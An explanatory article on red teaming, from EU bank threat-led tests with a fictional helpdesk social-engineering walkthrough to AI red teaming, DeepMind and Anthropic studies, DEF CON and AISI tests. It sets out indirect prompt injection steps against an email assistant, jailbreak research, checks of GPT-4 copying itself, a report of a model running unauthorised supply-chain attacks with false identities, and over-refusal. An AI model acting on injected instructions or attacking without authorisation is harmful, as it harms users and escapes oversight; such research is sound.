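The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least once every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the tests of the euro area's largest banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and the European Commission's detailed regulation state what a test must achieve, while the TIBER-EU framework is non-binding guidance on how to do it.

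In this example, the ECB selects a large bank whose business customers send payments through it all day. The rules described are real, but the bank and its weaknesses are fictional.

The bank first forms its control team. The ECB's framework requires members to have access to the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so our bank includes its chief information security officer. The bank then hires the attackers, who must come from outside because of its size. Smaller firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three. The European Commission's regulation requires the red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each, and the firm supplying them must provide five references. One company may supply both the threat researchers and the testers, but it must keep the two groups separate.

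To set the scope, the bank lists the functions whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The ECB suggests listing at most ten. Our bank includes business payments and online banking, and sets at least one flag for each system behind them. For the payment system, the flag is to create and approve a one-euro payment to an account opened for the purpose. The testers may enter through any part of the bank's network and cross it to reach the flag, as a thief would.

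The threat researchers then study the bank from outside. They search for leaked passwords, internet addresses that resemble the bank's, outdated software visible from the internet and revealing posts by employees. They find that the bank has named its payment software in a job advertisement and that several payment clerks list their duties on a networking site. They also profile three likely attackers: a gang that sends fraudulent payment orders, like the thieves who stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016; extortionists who would shut down online banking; and spies who would copy client records. They choose these three because the scenarios must between them cover damage to the accuracy, availability and confidentiality of the bank's systems and data.

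The testers turn each scenario into a plan for getting in, moving through the network and getting out. The plan includes the rules of engagement and alternative routes in case one fails. The testers may deceive employees within agreed ethical limits, but may not threaten, bribe or blackmail them. A real gang might well do so, so the bank learns little from the test about how it would cope with a bribed clerk.

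In the first weeks, the testers gather information and prepare their tools. They send payment clerks emails with a false login page, but the bank's filter stops them. One tester then telephones the helpdesk, posing as a clerk locked out while travelling, and gives the clerk's job title and manager's name, both found online. The helpdesk resets the password. The testers log in through the bank's remote-access software and search shared folders until they find a file containing an administrator's password. They record every action and report at least weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers.

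The payment system requires a second person to approve each order, and by the seventh week the testers have not worked out how it assigns approvers. The control team gives them a short description, a form of help known as a leg-up. The ECB accepts such help if a skilled attacker with more time could have learned the same thing, but advises against giving testers direct access to a flag or turning off a security measure for them.

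In the ninth week, an analyst notices the administrator's account logging in from an unfamiliar machine and disables the account. The security chief receives the report, stops colleagues from calling the police and, with the test manager's approval, lets the analyst's response stand. The testers wait several days and return using another account. If the analyst had discovered that the attack was a test, the bank might have had to continue with limited purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together. During the attack, the Commission's regulation allows this only as a last resort. In one version, "catch-and-release", defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on.

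The testers reach the payment flag in the eleventh week but never manage to shut down online banking. Their report must include this failure along with the successes.

The control team lead now tells the defenders about the test. For each step of the attack, they must list what they detected and attach the matching log entries. During the replay, both sides discover that the monitoring software had flagged the first remote login. A contractor on the night shift had closed the alert, assuming the clerk was travelling. The testers also explain what they would have tried with more time.

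A purple teaming exercise follows, this time as a planned part of the test. The testers repeat the suspicious login while the defenders adjust their alerts, so the defenders can immediately check whether the changes work. Afterwards the testers remove their hidden access, delete the passwords they collected and give the bank a list of the accounts they broke into.

The bank writes its remediation plan last. For the helpdesk, the shortcoming is that staff reset a password for a stranger. The root cause is that the procedure lets them identify callers by details anyone can find online, so disciplining the employee who took the call would not fix the problem. The bank decides that staff must call back on a registered number, and makes the head of the helpdesk responsible for the change by a set date. The plan must also mention any risk in the remedy, in this case that employees locked out abroad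 will wait longer.

Once the authority approves the summary and the plan, it issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so the bank does not have to repeat the test for authorities in other EU countries. The attestation lists any functions in scope that the testers left untested. It does not guarantee that the bank is secure, and the ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

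### When the flaw belongs to someone else

Suppose the testers also found a previously unknown flaw in the remote-access software. The bank can work around the flaw but cannot repair it, because another company makes the software. Thousands of other organisations may be using the same product. The testers' contract forbids them to publish a warning without permission, and a public warning would also alert criminals.

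Security specialists use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an agreed process for telling those affected by a flaw before making it public. The finder reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer, which investigates and prepares a fix. The two agree on a date for the manufacturer to release the fix with a public notice, which usually includes an identifying number that scanning software can then use. If the manufacturer does not respond, the finder may go to a public coordinating body or publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, popularized a 90-day deadline.

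Coordinated disclosure can take place without red teaming. An independent researcher who finds a flaw by chance can report it this way, with no contract and no adversary to imitate. A red team reports to the organisation that commissioned it, while coordinated disclosure is meant to benefit everyone else affected by the same flaw.

### The same bank through a scan and a penetration test

Under DORA, a bank must also test all systems that support its critical functions at least once a year. The methods listed in the law include vulnerability scans and penetration tests, and the bank must have procedures for correcting whatever the tests find. Our bank runs vulnerability scans and penetration tests in the months before the threat-led test.

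The scan takes a weekend. Software contacts every machine it can reach, identifies the programs and versions running on each, and compares them with published flaws. It finds a subsidiary's old server, which everyone had forgotten and which lacks several years of security updates. Of the three methods, only the scan covers so many machines, and it is cheap enough to repeat every week. But it only finds published flaws, and there are none for the online banking portal because the bank wrote it itself.

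For the penetration test, the bank gives two specialists two weeks to attack that portal. They log in as an ordinary customer, change the account number in a request, and receive another customer's statement. A scanner would have missed this flaw because the portal was working normally, and only a person who understood whose statement it was could see the problem. The testers demonstrate the flaw and explain how to fix it. The bank's security staff know the dates and ignore the alerts that the test sets off, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to an intruder. The helpdesk is not part of the portal, so the testers never call it.

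| Weakness in the invented bank | Scan | Penetration test of the portal | Threat-led test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten server without updates | Found | Out of scope | Missed |
| Portal shows other customers' statements | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Helpdesk resets a stranger's password | Missed | Out of scope | Found |
| Administrator's password in a shared file | Missed | Out of scope | Found |
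| Night shift closes a genuine alert | Missed | Not tested | Found |

The threat-led test missed two weaknesses because the testers already had a working route to the payment system and no reason to examine every server or every page of the portal. A bank that replaced its scans with red teaming would therefore know a great deal about one route but much less about the rest of its systems. The NSA's white paper treats the levels as a cycle for this reason. After a red team exercise, the organisation reconsiders its security and decides which kind of test it needs next.

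The European Commission considers conventional penetration tests detailed and useful, but notes that they often cover a single system in isolation. They do not assess a targeted attack on an entire organisation, including its people and processes.

### Disputes over the boundary

Official documents disagree on whether red teaming includes penetration testing or the reverse. The University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming as any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour, if the results are measured and used to improve defences. It also describes penetration testers as mimicking real-world attacks, which would make most penetration tests a form of red teaming. DORA implies the reverse by calling a red team exercise a threat-led penetration test. NIST puts red team exercises under its penetration testing control, and the Canadian version reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2)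 Penetration Testing* describes them as extending the objectives of penetration testing.

The disagreement matters most for exercises that have some features of each. One team might spend three weeks secretly breaking into a company without imitating any particular attacker, while another might copy a known gang's techniques one by one as the defenders watch. People who consider surprise essential would call only the first exercise red teaming, and those who consider adversary emulation essential would count only the second. The NSA paper leans towards emulation, since it requires a threat-based opposing force but allows red teaming to take place either without notice or as part of a larger exercise. It also acknowledges that many organisations inside and outside government did not accept its categories.

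Commercial interests add to the confusion. Security practitioners have long complained that some consultancies sell ordinary penetration tests as red teaming because the name sounds grander and can justify a higher fee. Clients rarely publish their contracts or the reports they receive, so it is hard to know how common this is. The European Commission evidently saw some risk of mislabelling, because its regulation requires banks to make sure that the firms they hire can perform intelligence-led red team tests "and not only penetration tests". A bank's supervisor can check the testers' experience before the contract is signed and refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules. A company outside such a scheme has to protect itself by asking the seller which attacker the team will imitate, who will know about the exercise, and whether the defenders' response is part of the result.

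## How the term passed to generative AI, and what it now covers

Some technology companies had AI red teams in their security departments before chatbots became popular. Microsoft set one up in 2018, and Facebook had one by 2020. These teams treated an AI model as software that criminals or rivals might attack. According to CSET, Google has described attacks that include stealing a copy of a model, which would let a thief use it without the developer's controls. Google also lists backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger word. NVIDIA's team looks for attacks at every stage of building an AI system and holds tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure.

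Work of this kind kept most of the computer security meaning, because the testers considered an outside attacker and what that attacker would want. Chatbots can also fail without any intrusion, by insulting a user or giving dangerous advice while their software runs exactly as built. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. In two 2022 research papers, "red teaming" meant searching for such outputs, with software as the tester in one and people in the other.

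### One language model tests another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out to supplement handwritten test questions, which are expensive and limited in variety. The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their method has three steps:

1. A "red" language model writes a question.
2. The model under test replies.
3. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, judges the reply.

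The researchers tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, and also used Gopher as the red model. They gave the red model the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and let it continue the list until they had half a million questions. Few of the questions were themselves offensive, but 18,444 of them (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

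The researchers then trained the red model to provoke the chatbot more often, rewarding it for each offensive reply. One version succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot reliably gave offensive replies when asked what it would do if it were invisible. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists this tendency to repeat a successful pattern, known as mode collapse, as a weakness of the method. A high success rate may therefore mean that the red model found one flaw thousands of times.

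The same approach turned up other problems. In 1,709 replies the chatbot reproduced at least thirteen consecutive words of its training data. When the red model asked for the chatbot's phone number, the chatbot once gave the number of a hospital. Developers might fix some problems by deleting text from the training data. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, which the researchers found 546 times in that data.

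The DeepMind paper used "red teaming" for automatically finding where a model is harmful, which included both simulating attackers and checking how a product treats its customers. The team wanted well-formed questions that represented the failures ordinary users might meet, for example when asking a chatbot for its phone number. It also intended the harder questions to stand in for hostile users, and in a later experiment it told the red model to play someone subtly provoking the chatbot.

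The team also cautioned that if no question drew a harmful reply, that would be evidence of low risk only for questions like the ones tested. The classifier was a further limit, since it could miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Later in 2022, the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study that used people as the attackers. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

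Each worker wrote a short description of a planned attack and then chatted with an AI assistant, with instructions to "make the AI behave badly". After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. A typical conversation lasted up to four exchanges, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A task of five conversations paid between $7.50 and $9.50 on Mechanical Turk, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour. They did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection against harmful replies, from almost none to dedicated safety training.

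The researchers gave a brief list of example topics but left "harmful" undefined because they considered it too subjective. This made the results hard to score. By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 conversations. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among all the raters was 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 for a simple choice between success and failure. The count of attacks is reliable, but the success rate depends heavily on who did the judging.

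The open instructions were meant to encourage creativity, but the results were uneven. About 50 workers produced 80 per cent of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which earned them money quickly but taught the researchers little. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff found that a model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the published data. Some workers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers could not be sure they knew enough to judge whether the answers would work.

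Among the models that Anthropic had trained on people's preferences, larger ones were harder to attack, as scored by an automated judge. Models with weaker protection showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size for any type of model.

Ganguli and colleagues defined red teaming as probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs", so an exercise that leads to no change in the model is incomplete. Anthropic used the workers' choices between paired replies to train the automated judge, which then helped to train safer models. The researchers also listed questions they could not settle alone, including who should do the red teaming and what counts as a successful attempt.

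### Experts before GPT-4, and the public at DEF CON

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test early versions. Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, so they could judge answers that a crowdworker could not. OpenAI called all of this red teaming, but it covered different kinds of testing. Some experts tried to get past the model's refusals. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested the model's abilities, which did not require defeating a safeguard. It examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this in preliminary tests.

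OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, that people used "red teaming" for a broad range of methods. It said it was working towards clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurances, but kept "red teaming" for simplicity.

Five months later the term reached a much wider public. At the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to chatbots, about 74 each, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. In a White House post, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

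The event followed the format of a hacking competition. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a format like that of the quiz show Jeopardy!, with problems in information integrity, privacy and societal harm. David Karnowski, a community college student who took part, said the work was done "through language, not through code" (Michigan Public, 2023).

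Little in the contest would look like a red-team exercise to a network security specialist. The organisers chose the objectives and shared them with the contestants, and there were no defenders to evade. The companies did not have to respond on the day. The Star's *Don’t expect quick fixes in ‘red-teaming’ of AI models* (2023), an Associated Press report, reported that findings would not be public until about February 2024. The contest was better suited to showing thousands of people how easily a chatbot goes wrong, and CSET praised it for that.

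The organisers changed the design the following year. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants in the second event concentrated on reporting flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off prompts that would make several models fail. They used Inspect, a testing framework built by the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). This brought the event closer to coordinated disclosure, where a finder must describe a flaw well enough for someone else to act on it.

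### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The US government put a definition into an official document on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an order on AI. The text of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines "AI red-teaming" in two sentences, and nearly every phrase settles something about who or what qualifies:

- **"a structured testing effort"**. Casual experiments do not qualify, but the order sets no minimum for time, staff or planning. The basic activity is testing, and an attack is one possible form of it.
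- **"to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system"**. A vulnerability is something an attacker can exploit. A flaw can be any defect. The order's definition of an AI system takes in any software or hardware that operates even partly by using AI, so a finished product qualifies as readily as a bare language model.
- **"often in a controlled environment"**. Testers can work on a separate copy with no real customers. The testers in the bank exercise attacked live systems.
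- **"in collaboration with developers of AI"**. The people who built the system know about the test and may help with it.
- **"most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'"**. A dedicated team is usual but optional, which leaves room for crowds and software.
- **"adopt adversarial methods"**. The testers borrow an attacker's techniques. They need not choose a particular attacker or pursue that attacker's goals.

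The second sentence ends with examples of what testers might find: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. Of these, only misuse clearly involves a person with bad intentions. "Limitations" could cover anything the system does poorly, such as arithmetic.

A controlled environment and the developers' help would suit a penetration test but spoil an unannounced exercise. The word "often" makes both conditions optional, so an unannounced attack would still meet the definition, but the drafters evidently did not consider it typical.

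The definition in the White House order closely resembles one from a 2020 report on trustworthy AI by Miles Brundage and many co-authors. The report described red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by dedicated teams that try to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods". The order's definition keeps the reference to methods but omits the attacker's mindset.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the order's definition of red teaming is clearly not limited to security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. Other commentators read the familiar cybersecurity meaning into the order, as Federal News Network's *Why red-teaming is crucial to the success of Biden's executive order* did. Its readers might have expected much more than the order required.

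A broad definition was useful because the order dealt with discrimination and fraud as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A definition that required an attacker would have left out harms to people who use a system as intended. But the broad definition was a poor basis for comparing companies.

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI attached a reporting duty to the term. Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government their red-team results, along with the steps they had taken to improve on them. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's briefing, noted that it was unclear exactly which models would qualify. The order described them as models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading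 human control. It counted a model even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users from its dangerous abilities. The government wanted to know what a model could do without those safeguards, which testing its refusals alone might not reveal.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty to report ended with it, and developers and researchers kept the broad usage.

### What people call red teaming in 2025 and 2026

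Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods in November 2026, of which 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. The term now commonly refers to four kinds of work, and a large developer may pay for all of them.

Expert probing is the closest successor to the work on GPT-4. A developer gives specialists access to a model for a few hours or weeks, and they look for failures in their own fields. These fields now vary widely. Feffer and colleagues include an exercise on copyright at an academic medical centre and another that tested models from Spanish and Basque perspectives.

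Crowds still take part in red teaming, for wages or prizes. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI and others, the public made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to violate their instructions. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through other software, such as sending emails or making purchases. Feffer and colleagues found that human participants are frequently told what they must not do, while AI attackers are often told that ethical limits do not apply to them.

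Automated attack generation has moved beyond lists of ordinary questions. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, the method Feffer and colleagues used for their experiment, an attacking model writes a prompt for the model under test, and a third model scores the reply from 1 to 10. The attacker uses the score to revise the prompt and tries again. The researchers needed this loop because the attacker's first drafts did not work. Even with it, success rates in their main experiment were mostly below one in four.

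Developers use such attacks to prepare their defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to "intensive automated red-teaming" that finds universal jailbreaks, which are reusable prompts that get past a model's refusals on many different requests. In the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Here "red-teaming" means a stage of engineering that may run continuously without a human attacker.

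The fourth use is an attack on a whole product. Microsoft's AI red team, for instance, reported in 2025 on its experience with 100 generative AI products. Email assistants and other agents have made this work more urgent, because an attacker may be able to control them without ever talking to them. The technique, known as indirect prompt injection, works like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email that contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background.
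2. The victim asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages.
3. The assistant passes the emails to its language model, which receives the victim's request and the attacker's instruction as parts of the same text.
4. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, the assistant may search the mailbox for invoices and forward them to the attacker.

The user in this case has done nothing wrong. The attacker is an outsider with an aim and a route into the system. The test covers the mailbox and the permission to forward messages as well as the model, so a model that never produces offensive text can still fail.

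Feffer and Sinha describe red teaming as a "big-tent idea", and the term now covers work by people who share few methods. A chemist judging a synthesis recipe and an engineer hiding text in an email might both call themselves AI red teamers.

### Confusion with capability elicitation

Capability elicitation tests what a model can do, whether or not anyone is attacking it. It is easy to confuse with red teaming because both can produce the same dangerous answer.

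A biologist might test a chatbot for information about making a pathogen. When red teaming the product, the biologist tests its safeguards by trying to get round the refusals and filters as an attacker would. Capability elicitation tests what the model knows, so the developer may supply a version without refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The biologist then judges whether its answers would help somebody make the pathogen.

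If the biologist gets no useful help, what that shows depends on whether the test used the product or the unrestricted model. If the product refused every request, the model may still contain the information, and someone with a better jailbreak could extract it. If the unrestricted model gave useless answers, a jailbreak would help an attacker little, although the biologist may have asked badly or given up too early. When a developer announces only that experts "red-teamed the model for biological risks", the public cannot tell which of these results it got.

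Cybersecurity tests show the difference more clearly, because the model is the attacker and the systems it attacks exist only to measure its skill. AISI tests hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), the institute used 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty and built the advanced ones with two security firms.

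AISI's hardest test of this type used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier network, The Last Ones. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all twelve runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

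The result is strong evidence of what the newer models can do to a fairly well-secured network, although a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI intended and no defenders were trying to remove them. The safeguards were off, so the test does not show whether a member of the public could get the released product to carry out such an attack, which is what a red team would test.

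AISI files its report on Zero Energy under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems" and uses the label "Red Team" for other work, such as a test, reported in September 2026, of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software supply chains in simulations without authorisation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model did so in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, inventing false identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

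The Zero Energy results show that a model can attack, and the supply-chain results show how often one does so without permission. Neither test involves a person trying to defeat the model's refusals. AISI's label makes sense if the possible adversary is the model itself. War games and bank tests have no real counterpart to this, because their red teams know they are playing a part.

### Whether an adversary is necessary

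Some security specialists think that most AI exercises should not be called red teaming. CSET reports their view that writing prompts to provoke a chatbot is closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software past its normal limits to see when it fails. Imitating an adversary also narrows the search for harms. Ganguli and colleagues describe the space of possible harms from a language model as unknown and unbounded, but a team that imitates an extortionist can ignore most of that space and concentrate on whatever would help with extortion.

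But requiring an adversary can also exclude harms that matter. The chatbot that gave out a hospital's phone number would have sent stray calls to the hospital even with no attacker involved. A chatbot that speaks more harshly about some groups can hurt them without anyone planning it. CSET itself wanted AI testing to cover both harm from malfunction and defence against attackers, and criticised the narrow focus on prompts for neglecting security.

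Older military practice gives some support to the view that red teaming does not need an adversary. Israel's devil's advocates and the CIA's Red Cell challenged their colleagues' beliefs without having to play an enemy. But a crowdworker who provokes a chatbot is not doing that job either. A critic in the military sense might question whether the company should release the product at all, or whether its theory of the risks is right. The crowdworker sees only a chat window and has no access to such decisions.

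Whatever an exercise is called, a failure rate means something different when there is an adversary. In the DeepMind study, idle questions drew offensive replies 3.7 per cent of the time. If real customers asked similar questions, about one reply in 27 would be offensive, which is alarming for a popular product. An attacker who can keep trying would need about 27 attempts, on average, to succeed once. Halving the rate would greatly improve matters for customers but delay the attacker by only a few minutes, because the attacker only needs the failure to be possible.

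### Five hard cases

The six questions introduced at the start show how much current uses of the term differ. The cases below are typical, except the last, which is the Zero Energy test. In the first, a crowdworker has 40 minutes to make a chatbot say something offensive. In the second, a developer runs software that writes and refines attack prompts. In the third, a group of experts checks whether a model can help make a weapon. In the fourth, someone plants a hidden instruction in an email assistant's inbox with its owner's permission. In the fifth, AISI sets a model to attack a test network.

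| Question | Crowdworker task | Automated prompt generator | Weapons experts | Planted email | Model attacks test network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which adversary? | Any ill-disposed user | A generic attacker, or none | A would-be weapon maker if safeguards are on; otherwise none | An outsider who can send email | The model, standing in for someone who misuses it |
| What is in scope? | One chatbot, almost any topic | Whatever the instructions and the classifier cover | One field of dangerous knowledge | The model, the mailbox and its permissions | The model's hacking ability |
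| Do the defenders know? | Yes, the developer runs the task | Yes, the developer runs the software | Yes, the developer grants access | The owner chooses whether to tell its security staff | There are no defenders |
| What counts as success? | The worker thinks the reply is bad | A score above a threshold | Experts judge that the answers would help | The assistant obeys the planted instruction | The model takes over the network |
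| Who receives the result? | The developer | The developer | The developer, sometimes a government | The product's owner | AISI, the developer and the public |
| Who must act? | Nobody, unless the developer has committed itself | Nobody, unless the developer has committed itself | The developer, if its safety policy requires it | The owner, if its security policy requires it | Nobody in particular |

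The planted email fits the computer security meaning best because it involves a plausible attacker and a concrete objective. If the owner tells the security staff in advance, the exercise is closer to a penetration test.

The crowdworker plays a hostile user, but a vaguely defined one, under a strict time limit and with pay that rewards speed. Whether the work helps the developer improve depends on what the developer does with the results. Anthropic used its workers' choices in training, but another company might only publish the number of attacks.

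The prompt generator is a tool that a red team can use, not a red team itself. Penetration testers also use automated tools, and nobody calls a vulnerability scanner a red team. Someone still has to choose which attacker the generator should imitate and decide what to do about the results. Without those decisions, the generator produces a long list of successful prompts, just as a scanner produces a list of outdated servers.

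The weapons experts are red teaming if they have to overcome the model's refusals and filters, and doing capability elicitation if the developer has removed those safeguards. If they do both in one week, the developer should report two results.

Although the Zero Energy test looks most like an attack, it fits the term "red teaming" least. The models carried out a real intrusion, but AISI was not trying to improve the defences of Zero Energy, which exists only for testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did urge organisations to reassess their own resilience after seeing the results, but none of them had been the target. A company that used GPT-6.2 Astra to attack its own network, without warning its security staff, would be red teaming in the old sense, with the model as the red team.

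## The charge of security theater, and the evidence on scope

A developer can run any of these exercises and announce that it has red-teamed its model. Critics argue that such announcements reassure people more than the testing justifies, and some call this security theater.

### Where the phrase comes from

In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), the American security writer Bruce Schneier uses "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of his examples is the uniformed guard who checks visitors' photo ID in an office building, though nobody, he says, has explained how carrying ID makes a visitor less dangerous. Another is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with no bullets in their guns.

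Schneier's earlier essay *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines the phrase more gently, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", and argues that it can be worth having. Some hospitals put a radio tag on each newborn's ankle, which sets off an alarm if anyone carries the baby out of the maternity ward. Kidnappers take about one American baby in 375,000, so the tags can prevent very few crimes. But new mothers fear kidnapping more than the risk warrants, and the tags bring their fear closer to the actual risk. Security theater becomes a problem when it makes people feel safer than they are. Schneier thinks politicians and corporations usually use it this way, to avoid the hard work of protecting people.

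The 2009 definition depends on what a measure achieves, and the 2007 definition on its purpose. Suppose a developer commissions an exercise mainly to have something to announce, but fixes one flaw that the testers find. The exercise is theater by the 2007 definition but not by the 2009 one. Outsiders seldom know why a company commissioned a test, so they do better to judge how much safer the test made the model and how much safer people now believe the model is.

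### The argument in four premises

The full charge against AI red teaming runs as follows:

1. Exercises lack a stated scope.
2. They emulate no real attacker.
3. Their findings oblige nobody to act.
4. Companies and officials nevertheless cite them as assurance.

If all four are true, red teaming makes people feel much safer without making them much safer.

The fourth premise is necessary because an exercise is theater only if it misleads an audience. A sloppy test that nobody hears about wastes money but misleads no one. The other three premises explain why an exercise might protect people poorly, but none is decisive alone. Testers with a vague scope can still make a product safer if the developer fixes what they find, and a chatbot that gives out a hospital's phone number does harm without any attacker. The charge is strongest against a single exercise with all the faults. Finding no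 scope in one exercise and no follow-through in another does not show that either is theater.

There is reasonable evidence that people cite red teaming as assurance. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) describe a routine that they compare with the way governments manage fear of terrorism. A company acknowledges public concern about its models and points to safety work already under way, including red teaming. Officials then write the same methods into policy, as the White House did in its 2023 order. Spelda and Stritecky argue that this routine changed what people accept as evidence of safety, although the methods cannot guarantee safety. Their evidence from company statements and government documents shows that institutions offered and accepted red teaming as reassurance, but they did not measure whether anyone felt safer.

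CSET (2025) reached a similar view after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry. A company that promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to try to measure how safe the model is, but listeners often hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Experts also expect a lot from red teaming. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should bring in outside red teams before deploying powerful models. People can agree with this sensible recommendation without believing that a red team certifies a model as safe.

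### Six exercises, 104 papers and the comments to NIST

Feffer and Sinha brought the phrase "security theater" into the debate about generative AI, borrowing it from a 2014 article in *The Atlantic* about airport screening. They examined reports of real exercises, the research literature, and public comments to the US government.

The researchers found six exercises by searching reports and news stories. Five were companies' tests of their own models: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

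The purpose of these exercises was often vague. The testers of Claude 2 looked for risks to national security, but more organisers set a broad target such as "harmful" behaviour. Nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might fail, so these organisers hoped that a varied group of testers, left to themselves, would explore many different risks. Testers with little time did not always do so. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, kept returning to whatever worked, while two of the companies reported working with experts for six or seven months before release.

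In other cases the scope existed but nobody had written it down. When software carries out the attacks, a classifier trained on existing examples labels which replies are offensive. Kinds of offence missing from those examples are out of scope, whatever the organisers intended. Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat included open-ended experiments to find out what the underlying model could do, which the company called red teaming but which are closer to capability elicitation.

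Feffer and Sinha sorted the 104 papers in their literature survey by type of risk and method of attack. They coined the terms *dissentive*, for risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and *consentive*, for risks people agree about, such as leaking private information. The methods fall into four groups. In "brute force", people write the attacks and judge the results by hand. In the second group, AI does some of that work. In algorithmic search, software keeps altering a prompt until the model fails. Targeted attacks exploit a particular part or weakness of the system, such as a step in its training or its poorer handling of less common languages.

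| Method of attack | Dissentive risk | Consentive risk | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| **Total** | **69** | **19** | **14** | **2** | **104** |

About two thirds of the papers dealt only with disputed harms. The researchers think this misdirects effort, because a developer who trains a model to avoid anything contentious may end up with one that refuses to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Disputed harms also make scope harder to state, since an organiser who tells testers to look for "hate speech" hasn't set a boundary until someone defines the term.

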